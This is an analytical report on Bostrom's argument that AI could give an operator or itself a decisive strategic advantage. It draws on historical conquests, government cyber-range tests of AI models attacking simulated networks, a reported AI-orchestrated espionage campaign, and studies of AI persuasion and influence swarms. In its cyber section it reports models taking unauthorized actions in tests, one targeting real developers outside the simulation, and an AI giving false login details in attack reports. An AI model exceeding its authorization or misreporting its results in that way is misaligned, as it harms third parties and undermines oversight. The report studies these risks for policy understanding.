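From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage, or been able to get one, and asks why it didn't create a singleton (pages 87 to 90). The philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann both wanted the United States to launch or threaten a first strike. In 1946, the US government proposed the Baruch plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency and removed the great powers' vetoes on nuclear matters. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that other countries could easily outvote the Soviet Union.

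The advantage may not have been decisive. In the discussion of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one commenter pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have defeated it. Grace also remarked that even if the United States could have dominated the world, a small group within the country would have found it hard to do so.

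Bostrom gives several reasons why people might not use such an advantage if they had it, including risk aversion. Few people would stake everything they own on a coin flip that might double it, and a state wouldn't usually risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of having ten times as much. Both bets break even on average. If the odds were slightly better, an AI that valued every extra square mile equally would take the bet, but most governments still wouldn't. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a magazine article that retells the chapter, attributes the uneasy peace of the Cold War to this kind of caution.

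People also follow rules that forbid certain acts whatever the benefits, and they often don't know how a drastic act will turn out. Revolutionaries who win, for example, seldom get the society they promised. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to see the situation more clearly, so uncertainty would restrain it less.

Conspirators also have to worry about one another, a problem that an AI doesn't have if it is a single unified agent. Suppose 60 members of a group of 100 seize power and exclude the other 40. Then 35 of the 60 could exclude the remaining 25, and 20 of those 35 could exclude the other 15. Anyone who joins the first plot might be a victim of the next, so all 100 have a reason to keep to the existing rules.

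An operator with an obedient AI is somewhere in between. Operators are people, so they may still be cautious, follow rules and fear disaster. A company that already makes a fortune has a lot to lose from a failed power grab. But the operator needs far fewer accomplices, which is a central worry in recent reports on AI-enabled coups. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak. If copies of the AI could do most of the work of a comparable project, five people might be enough to direct it, and they could trust one another more easily than a hundred people could.

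The last restraint is the destruction a war would cause. A nuclear war would have been almost unthinkably destructive, even for the country that won it. Bostrom points out that a country with a large enough technological lead might disarm all the others without hurting anyone, and would then find a first strike much more tempting. This applies to human operators as well as to AIs, since better technology reduces the destruction an operator has to be willing to cause.

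### What an obedient AI gives its operator

Chapter 10 compares several kinds of superintelligence. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a command and waits for the next one, while a sovereign pursues broad goals without waiting for commands. Oracles appeal to people worried about safety because an AI that only has to produce answers is easier to confine.

However, confining the AI doesn't limit what a person can do with its answers. On page 148, Bostrom warns that an oracle working exactly as intended "could give a decisive strategic advantage to its operator". He repeats the warning for genies when he compares the different kinds of AI, and adds that an oracle offers only limited protection against foolish use and that power might corrupt whoever controls it (pages 156 to 158).

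A sovereign could be safer in this respect. Its designers could build it to give nobody special influence and to resist later attempts to change its aims. But they would have to get those aims right the first time, because nobody could correct them afterwards. People would have to choose between trusting the AI and trusting its operator. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn later considered what governments should give extra weight to in long-term policy for such systems, in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018).

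An oracle is also slow to act, however fast it thinks, because people have to ask the questions and carry out the advice. Grace considers this problem for genies in *Superintelligence 15*. Checking in only once a day would barely slow an AI down, but needing a person to understand every decision could slow it greatly. If each decision took five minutes to review, a thousand decisions a day would keep about ten people busy full-time, and a million would need more than 10,000. Grace suspects that closely supervised AIs may be unable to compete with autonomous ones.

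Chapter 10 therefore supports the claim that obedience doesn't prevent a seizure of power, but it gives less support to the claim that speed would cause one, since an oracle's advice could be decisive because it is brilliant rather than fast. To win through speed, an operator has to let the AI act, and will then understand less of what it is doing.

### A 10,000-fold gain in productivity

In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. That would raise its output to $10 trillion a year, which he noted was still only a modest fraction of what the world economy produced at the time, about $80 trillion. A 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries.

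Copying an AI makes a 10,000-fold increase more plausible. A billion dollars a year pays for about 5,000 employees at $200,000 each, and 10,000 times as many is 50 million. Karnofsky's estimates for the first human-level AI ranged from about 30 million copies to several hundred million. If each copy were as useful as an employee, the number of copies alone could supply most or all of the increase. A company that already spent $100 billion a year would need only a 100-fold gain to reach $10 trillion.

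This calculation assumes that no one else improves. Grace pointed out in the same discussion that before the crossover, most of an AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. If competitors can run copies too, the operator needs a lead over their AIs as well as their human staff.

Another commenter thought Christiano's requirement was too strict, since a project might need to dominate only a small, well-chosen part of the economy, or might take wealth from others instead of producing it. Christiano replied that theft works only for someone who is better at it than the rest of the world. He thought AI seemed more suited to production than to war, which also takes a lot of equipment and personnel. He considered a dominant firm much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to steal the world's resources without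 serious repercussions.

Christiano allowed for one exception. If a resource suddenly became much more important than anyone had expected, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources might end up with 90 percent. Skill at AI research might be such a resource. But the change would have to be a surprise, because investors and governments that foresaw it would buy or seize the resource first. He also conceded that a sophisticated AI might do fairly well in an all-out conflict with an unprepared world, but he expected people to prepare once human-level AI looked plausible.

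After this exchange, the argument from speed and scale is still fairly plausible for limited gains, because an operator doesn't need a tenth of the world economy to ruin one competitor. World domination is much harder to achieve through volume alone, because the operator has to outgrow everyone else at once and they have every reason to interfere.

### More intelligence, more power?

Bostrom begins chapter 6 by claiming that humans dominate the Earth because our brains have slightly more faculties than those of other animals. In a review that Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 8*, computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that a much larger increase in brain size and complexity took place before humans appeared and brought no comparable gain in power. Bostrom expects a superintelligence to compare to us as we compare to mice. Davis asks what would happen if it compared to us more as an elephant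 compares to a mouse.

Brundage quotes a similar doubt from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. Whales and elephants have bigger brains than ours without being superintelligent, and Bengio suspects that growing complexity may stop both humans and machines from getting smarter. We might then get computers about as smart as people, with quick access to far more knowledge. Bengio considered this very different from superintelligence as Bostrom describes it, but it is quite close to an AI that has speed and scale without higher-quality intelligence.

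Both doubts weaken the argument from quality more than the argument from quantity. A commenter on *Superintelligence 8* asked why Bostrom attributes human success to general intelligence when he also says it came from passing on culture more efficiently. If sharing knowledge made people powerful, better storage, retrieval and communication might make AI powerful too. Copies that can pool what they learn already have that advantage, even if none of them is exceptionally intelligent.

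Another commenter noted that changes in human intelligence can't explain the enormous growth in human capabilities over the past 20,000 years, and attributed it to accumulated culture. Someone else had pointed out earlier that Stone Age humans spread across the planet, which chimpanzees never did. Some threshold of intelligence therefore seems necessary, but above it accumulated knowledge can greatly increase capabilities. Today's AI models learn from most of what people have written, so they start with much of that knowledge.

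People took thousands of years to accumulate knowledge partly because they had to test it against the world, and a faster mind can't necessarily speed up the tests. If it can't, a different form of Davis's objection would apply. Ten times as much thinking might bring much less than ten times as much power because something else, such as time for tests, would be in short supply.

### Copies with different owners

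On page 60, Bostrom lists copying and goal coordination as separate advantages of digital minds. Copies of one model that serve different owners have the advantage of copying but not of goal coordination.

The number of running copies of a model can therefore be a very misleading measure of the workforce its developer directs. Suppose a model has 10 million running copies and its developer uses 2 percent of them for its own projects. The developer directs 200,000 copies, while customers direct the other 9.8 million. The developer might be able to take back the computers its customers are using, but it would lose its revenue and the customers would notice immediately.

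Economist Robin Hanson makes a related objection, which Brundage also quotes. Hanson thinks intelligence is a name for having many good mental tools, so there is no one place to improve it. Innovation happens all over the world, and he sees no plausible way for one project to improve vastly faster than everyone else. If he's right, the copies will spread among many owners, whose AIs will improve at about the same rate.

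Bostrom can reply that ownership may become concentrated at the crossover, when the leader's AI starts to do most of the work of improving itself. Hanson's picture better fits the period before the crossover, which is the period that matters for an operator who relies on speed and scale. Rivals are also most likely to have similar machines during that period.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In the discussion of *Superintelligence 7*, one participant gave the Spanish conquests of the Aztecs and Incas as examples of a decisive strategic advantage. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro each defeated an empire of millions with a few hundred men. The participant argued that this wasn't a fluke because it happened twice.

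Others disputed how much of this the Spaniards had done themselves. They brought diseases to which the local people had no immunity, and they captured or killed their opponents' leaders. They also had far more than a few hundred people on their side, because local rebels joined them, mistakenly expecting to do well afterwards. Cortés had tens of thousands of allies from Tlaxcala and other cities. He also took over a larger Spanish force that the governor of Cuba had sent to arrest him.

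Daniel Kokotajlo, a writer on AI forecasting, replied that the local allies don't invalidate the comparison, because an AI would have allies too. An AI takeover might look like a war between human factions, with the AI advising one of them. This is a good answer to the point about allies, but it doesn't address disease, which killed a large part of the population and wasn't part of anyone's plan.

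Kokotajlo has also used a third precedent, Afonso de Albuquerque, who captured Goa, Malacca and Hormuz for Portugal between 1510 and 1515 with forces of at most a few thousand men. Disease is a much weaker explanation here, because people around the Indian Ocean had long lived with most of the diseases that Europeans carried. Afonso had better ships and guns, and some local help. Portugal never ruled the interior, but its fortified ports let it control and tax much of the region's sea trade, which looks more like capturing an industry than forming a singleton.

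These cases count against the idea that a group must outproduce its opponents before it can defeat them, since Spain's expeditions had a tiny fraction of the wealth of the empires they conquered. But the cases fit Christiano's exception quite well, because the Aztecs and Incas had never met such an enemy and had no time to prepare. The cases also support Davis in one respect, because the Spaniards weren't more intelligent than the people they defeated, so a difference in power this large doesn't require a difference in intelligence.

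The conquests are rather weak precedents for speed and scale. The conquistadors had better weapons and divided opponents, but they were vastly outnumbered. An operator with millions of copies would be in almost the opposite position. The conquerors also had the internal coordination problem that Bostrom describes. Pizarro fell out with his partner Diego de Almagro, whose supporters killed Pizarro in 1541.

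Two famous successes are also weak evidence of the odds. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force that Cortés took over, landed in Florida in 1528 and marched about 300 men inland in search of another rich empire. Four members of the expedition eventually reached Mexico City.

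## Weaknesses in software and networks

Computer security offers the best evidence on two of the premises: that much of the world's protection depends on how much work an attack would take, and that an AI could work on many weaknesses at once. Researchers can build an imitation of a company's network, let an AI attack it, and count how often the AI gets in, which they can't do with a court or a central bank.

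### Too much code and too few readers

The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, has about 40 million lines of code. A reviewer who read 200 lines an hour would need about 100 years of full-time work to read it once, and programmers would have rewritten much of it by then. Few people are good at finding security flaws, and they can't check everything, so some flaws survive for decades. Attackers are short of experts too, and for most attackers an obscure flaw isn't worth a month of an expert's time.

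After a software flaw is found, somebody has to write and test a fix, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install it. Installation is often the slowest step. A hospital, for example, can't restart its computers whenever it likes and may not know about all of them. Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later, the WannaCry attack spread through computers that still lacked the fix and disrupted about a third of the NHS trusts in England.

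Faster attackers can make an organisation unsafe even if its own practices stay the same. If it installs fixes 30 days after release, and attackers usually need 45 days to exploit a newly published flaw, it has 15 days to spare. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the organisation is exposed for 28 days, and installing fixes twice as fast would still leave it exposed for 13. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now wants IT teams to install fixes within hours and to connect fewer systems to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

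Richard Horne, who runs the NCSC, came close to stating premise 2 in November 2026. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that he expected more attacks because attackers could now find, at enormous scale, "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long", not because AI had invented new kinds of attack.

### Simulated networks, April to December 2026

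The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds imitation networks called cyber ranges. AISI says that one of them, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and that taking it over fully involves 32 steps. It estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do this.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that an Anthropic model had become the first to complete all 32 steps. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model had also completed a second range, Cooling Tower. In December, two OpenAI models completed a much harder range, Zero Energy.

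| Reported in 2026 | Simulated network | Model | Complete successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs |
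| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

These samples are small, so the difference between 3 and 6 successes in ten could easily be luck, and 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true success rate of about 80 percent. But the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors is much too large to be luck.

The April and May ranges were easy targets because they had no defenders and few defensive tools, and the models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and said it couldn't tell how the model would do against well-defended ones.

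The Zero Energy test imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and the models had to gain administrative control of the research part. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, with help from the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that, unlike The Last Ones, it had no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute's chief executive had expected it "to hold for a lot longer".

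The cost of an attack also fell. In April, *AI "Watershed Moment" or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) estimated that each complete success on The Last Ones cost $2,900 to $3,500, counting the failed runs. Bowley thought a human expert would be cheaper, at $1,750 to $2,625 for 14 hours of work. With AISI's figure of 20 hours, the expert would cost $2,500 to $3,800, about the same as the AI. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168, about what Bowley's expert charges for one hour. GPT-6 Astra's median run, by comparison, took 42.6 hours and cost $429. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

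### What the December test left out

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many of AISI's own caveats. Automated protection ran on the simulated computers, but there was no security team, and no AI responded to the attack. One standard Windows protection was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates. The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. A setup error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so they could skip a stage of the attack.

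The test's most important limit may be that it had no defenders. Fifteen hours is very fast for this kind of work, but it is long enough for a security team to notice something odd and disconnect a few machines. The test didn't measure how often a team would have noticed. In other ways, the test may understate what the model can do, because AISI thinks that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could have improved the results.

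AISI also ran the test with the models' safeguards switched off. OpenAI's *path to astra* reports that with safeguards on, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of the requests in a set of tests designed to get round its restrictions, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also monitors accounts that it considers risky, so a customer who keeps trying may attract attention. These safeguards matter a lot against a customer, but much less against the company that built the model or a state that can give that company orders, because either can have them turned off.

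### Speed, numbers or insight?

The models did original research during the December test. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. This looks like evidence for insight rather than speed.

But an attack can require original research without requiring an idea that people couldn't have had. SpecterOps employs people who break into clients' networks for a living, and nothing in AISI's account suggests that a good team of them would have failed at Zero Energy given enough time. If they could have succeeded, the models' advantage over people was speed and low cost. AISI's published results don't include a human attempt, so this is a guess, though probably a good one.

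The comparison between models, however, shows that better thinking had to come before more copies could help. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and an operator gains little by buying more copies of a model that always fails.

The improvement in thinking may have been modest. In a long attack, one mistake can waste all the work before it, so a small gain in reliability has a large effect. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard and any failure ended the run, a model that got each step right 96.3 percent of the time would finish 30 percent of its runs. At 98.4 percent per step, it would finish 60 percent.

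Separate challenges also show a big improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, though the gap is smaller than on Zero Energy. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a company that tests models for security risks, found that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34.

Better software around a model can also make up for a weaker model. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the consultancy Booz Allen tested the models on breaking into a live network, only Claude Mythos completed the task. Adding a cheap harness, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work, then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. Keeping the best models away from attackers will therefore delay attacks less than the ranking suggests.

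AISI also measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would take. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, almost a sixfold increase each year. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or slightly less than a threefold increase each year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. The estimates depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the best models completed nearly all of those, so AISI's tasks had become too short to measure these models properly.

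### Thirty targets and a few breaches

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, an account of attacks it had detected two months earlier. Anthropic believes a Chinese state-sponsored group used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation.

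The attackers got into only a few of their targets. Claude's reports included login details that didn't work and public information presented as secret. Someone had to check these claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Anthropic banned the accounts, told the affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

The campaign succeeded mostly through speed and volume. At its busiest, the AI made thousands of requests, often several per second, and the campaign relied mainly on tools already in common use. Anthropic put the AI's share of the tasks at 80 to 90 percent. If people's share took 10 to 20 percent of the original time, Amdahl's law would limit the speed-up to between five and ten times. The real limit could be quite different, since Anthropic's figure is a share of tasks, not hours. Some security researchers doubted the figure itself, and Anthropic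 published few technical details that would let others check it.

Breaching a few targets out of 30 is a success for a spy who would accept secrets from any large technology company. But an operator trying to ruin one particular competitor has probably failed, because that competitor is likely to be among the organisations that kept the attackers out. Trying many targets at once is most useful to an attacker who doesn't much mind which of them is breached. An operator with one target has to look for many weaknesses in the same organisation, where the same security team may notice several of the attempts.

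### Old weaknesses, found faster

For most of 2026, attacks did not increase nearly as much as these tests might suggest. In September, software makers were releasing fixes at record rates, but Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) noted that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. Then, on November 24, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents.

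None of the weaknesses used in these attacks was new, and the NCSC said the tools gave attackers no ability they would normally lack. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The NCSC attributed the lower cost largely to freely available attack software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. These attacks support the argument from speed and scale better than the December test does, because the attackers had neither the best models nor any new ideas.

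However, this evidence is biased towards attacks that organisations notice, and an attack that used a brilliant new idea might go unnoticed. More reports could also mean that people have got better at recognising AI-assisted attacks. Even so, NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) forecasts that much the same pattern will continue, with AI increasing the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile groups without fundamentally changing their goals.

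If most attacks exploit old weaknesses, established defences still work, including installing updates, limiting who can log in to what, and keeping good records of activity. Many organisations, such as small manufacturers and town councils, have got away with neglecting these defences because attackers didn't have time to target them, but an AI does.

### The same tools in defenders' hands

Defenders can run copies too, and they started with some advantages. They can read their own source code, they don't have to hide while they search, and one fix can protect everyone who installs it. Horne said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in October 2026, and large technology companies were fixing hundreds in a single update.

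Over two weeks, AISI staff used several models to look for mistakes in the setup of a test version of the institute's own research platform. AISI reports that they found and fixed several real problems, including a previously unknown one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. The institute employs some of the country's better-informed people on AI and hacking, so less expert organisations probably have more undiscovered problems.

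The low cost also helps defenders. At $168 a run, a company could have a model attack a copy of its network every month for about $2,000 a year. It would still need people to fix whatever the model found, and they cost far more than the model.

Anthropic also gave some defenders a head start. It didn't release Mythos Preview to the public in April, and it announced the model alongside a cybersecurity programme, Project Glasswing (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The programme let organisations responsible for widely used software use the model to look for flaws before attackers had anything similar. Such a head start helps only if the fixes reach people's computers before it ends, and it can't protect anyone from the developer itself.

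In the long run, software security depends heavily on how quickly new flaws appear. If a program gains 100 flaws a month and its maintainers find and fix 5 percent of the existing ones each month, the number of flaws will settle at 2,000, because 5 percent of 2,000 is 100. If AI lets the maintainers find and fix half of the flaws each month, the number falls to 200. But if AI also writes ten times as much code with just as many mistakes per line, the number climbs back to 2,000. Defenders therefore benefit in the long run only if AI increases the share of flaws fixed each month by a larger factor than it increases the number of new ones.

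### Fixing things in a hurry

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks attackers will gain more from AI than defenders, at least for now, because they can use it more freely. He cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are all technical and defenders' problems are all political. An attacker can exploit a flaw the night they find it, while a defender may first need a budget, a supplier's help and permission from a manager who worries that the fix will take the website down.

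Mistakes also harm defenders more than attackers, because a defender's agent that crashes a server causes the damage it was supposed to prevent, while an attacker loses little by crashing a stranger's server. Agents sometimes go beyond their instructions. In AISI tests in July, models took actions that nobody had authorized in 10 of 122 runs, and one model targeted real developers outside the simulation, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

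Software updates can cause serious failures even when no attacker is involved. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If each update has a one in a thousand chance of breaking something important, an organisation that installs ten a month has about a 1 percent chance of at least one such failure each month, while one that installs a thousand has a 63 percent chance.

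Something like this may have happened between November 11 and 17, 2026, when outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. Many people suspected AI. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. But the director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on the rush to fix flaws that AI had found.

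The agency's outage suggests that AI can disrupt an institution without breaking into it, though one failure is not much evidence and several large outages in a week can be a coincidence. When people find many real flaws at once, defenders must either leave systems exposed or change them faster than they can test the changes. Defenders face this choice whether the people looking for flaws are friendly or hostile.

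Defenders have a good chance of keeping up where one competent team can fix a product for everyone and the updates install themselves, as they do on most phones. Their chances are much worse in a hospital or factory with old equipment and two people in the IT department. If an AI finds flaws a hundred times faster, those two people have no more time to install the fixes than before, although AI could eventually take over some of their work.

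### What a breach does not give

In Zero Energy, success meant administrative control of the computers in one part of the network. Someone with that control over a real company's systems might be able to read its research, alter its records and lock out its staff. But employees would not have to obey them, banks and courts would not treat them as the owner, and the company's managers could switch the computers off.

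In 2020, Russian intelligence used compromised software from the company SolarWinds to get into nine US federal agencies and about 100 companies. It was one of the most successful espionage operations ever discovered. The spies could read what they liked for months, but they didn't gain the power to set tariffs or appoint officials. Once the agencies discovered the intrusion, they could remove the spies and continue their work.

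Control of a computer sometimes brings real authority. If a payment system sends money on any request from the right account, whoever controls the account controls the money. The thieves who took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 didn't need anyone to recognise them as its owners. A breach gives an intruder more power in an organisation that lets software make decisions without a person, and organisations are handing more decisions to software every year.

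A breach can also badly harm a competitor without giving the intruder any authority over it. In 2025, a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit, estimated the cost to the UK economy at about £1.9 billion. A smaller company might have gone bankrupt, which would have been enough for a rival that only wanted to eliminate it. But the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to help the company and its suppliers, and the factories started again.

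## Persuasion and impersonation at scale

Even after taking control of a company's computers, an intruder can gain authority over its employees only by persuading them or impersonating someone they already obey. AI could help with both.

Discussions of AI and persuasion often conflate three abilities: persuading one person more effectively, reaching more people, and appearing to be many people. A charity persuades more effectively when it teaches its canvassers to make a better case. It reaches more people when it hires ten times as many canvassers, and it appears to be many people when it sends a minister a thousand letters under invented names. The second and third abilities depend on volume. Experiments suggest that much of AI's advantage in the first comes from speed, although it sounds more like a matter of intelligence.

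### One conversation

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults chat with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people whom no AI had tried to persuade. A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved the average rating by nearly 12 points.

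Models told to argue with facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be persuasive. Models told to appeal to people's moral values did worse than both. Extra training in persuasion raised a small open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, from about 6 points to 9, matching an older version of GPT-4o. Using ten times as much computing to train a model added only about 1.6 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, which is evidence against the popular idea of an AI that persuades people by studying each one and finding the right words.

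Fact-checking rated 81 percent of the models' claims as accurate overall, but GPT-4o's share fell from 78 to 62 percent when it was told to use information. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. A month later, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's persuasive effect remained.

These experiments had no human persuaders, so they couldn't show whether AI was more persuasive than a skilled person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested that in 18,978 conversations for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They recruited professional canvassers, the best performers from an online persuasion tournament, and debaters, including four world champions. They offered prizes of up to £1,000 and later gave the debaters about eight hours of coaching on the AI that had beaten them.

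| Human persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a person.

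The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply and began almost instantly. The debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared completely. The slowed-down AI even had slightly longer conversations, writing roughly 350 words in total to the debaters' 280, so it was no better word for word than a champion debater. (The researchers restricted length and speed together, so we can't tell which mattered more.)

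This advantage is mostly one of speed, by the test used at the start of this report. A debater with a team of researchers preparing answers might well have matched the AI, but the study did not allow anyone to paste in prepared text.

Persuasiveness closely followed the number of checkable claims in a conversation. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. But when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect.

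### More listeners

Reaching a lot of people was cheap before AI, and political campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle. AI lets campaigns turn those messages into conversations. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

Suppose a campaign needs to change 100,000 votes, and each conversation has a 2 percent chance of changing one. (This is loosely based on the 1.9 points that lasted for months, although a shift on an opinion scale is not a vote.) The campaign would need 5 million conversations. At 14 minutes each, the median in the 2026 experiments, nearly 8,000 canvassers would have to work full-time for a month. Copies of an AI could hold all the conversations in a day. The AI would write about 1,900 words per conversation, which would cost around ten cents at Fable 5.2's price, or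 about half a million dollars in total.

The campaign also needs 5 million people who are willing to spend 14 minutes being argued with. The researchers paid participants about £12 an hour, or £2.80 per conversation. The participants' time therefore cost far more than generating the AI's text, and cheaper AI doesn't lower the cost of people's time.

A large influence operation can also reach fewer people than its volume suggests. During the 2016 US election campaign, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran such an operation on Twitter. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its content, and researchers found no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite this result in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), but they don't consider the operation a complete failure, because it also aimed to spread distrust. They attribute its limits partly to the cost and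 slowness of human staff, constraints that AI could remove. But more staff might not have helped if the people who saw the posts already agreed with them.

### Many voices

Appearing to be many people is persuasive because people reasonably treat agreement among strangers as evidence. Suppose ten strangers all say that an official took a bribe. If each would say so 60 percent of the time when it is true and 40 percent of the time when it is false, someone who was 50 percent sure beforehand should now be about 98 percent sure.

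If there is a 1 percent chance that one operator controls all ten accounts and would have made the accusation anyway, the same ten voices should leave the listener only about 61 percent sure. One stranger known to be genuine would have left them 60 percent sure. A listener who suspects nothing is therefore easy to deceive, but even a little suspicion means ignoring most real witnesses as well. Schroeder and colleagues point out that some operators may welcome being caught because it creates this suspicion.

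Their 2026 article in *Science*, which has Bostrom among its 22 authors, is mainly a forecast. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, work across platforms and need little human oversight. One operator could run thousands of such personas. The researchers expect swarms to fake public agreement, drive critics out of public life with harassment, and spread doubt about courts and electoral commissions until people accept emergency measures such as postponed elections. They say these harms depend on how platforms work and how governments respond.

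Evidence for the separate parts of this forecast is fairly good. One state-backed campaign published more articles while using AI, and a survey experiment detected no loss of credibility among readers. *TeleTwin* (2026), a paper on detecting influence operations on Telegram, cites both documented cases of fake-account networks that run on language models and a simulation in which such accounts made existing detectors less accurate. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns without direct human control.

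There is much less evidence of complete swarms in use. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (October 2026), by the article's lead author and a different group of colleagues, reported no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms were running influence operations at scale. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect teams of people and AI to come first, with people supplying local knowledge and judgment while AI supplies volume and translation. A successful swarm would be hard to detect, so the lack of evidence doesn't rule one out, but it doesn't support the forecast either.

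### The false fronts of October 2026

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI described two covert campaigns in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. It had banned the accounts responsible, which it traced to Russia and Iran.

The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre recruited local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These employees, rather than an AI, seem to have produced much of what the centre published. The operators also used ChatGPT to help create fake leaked documents, and some of their false claims spread so widely that officials denied them. But they used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports for an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI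 Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

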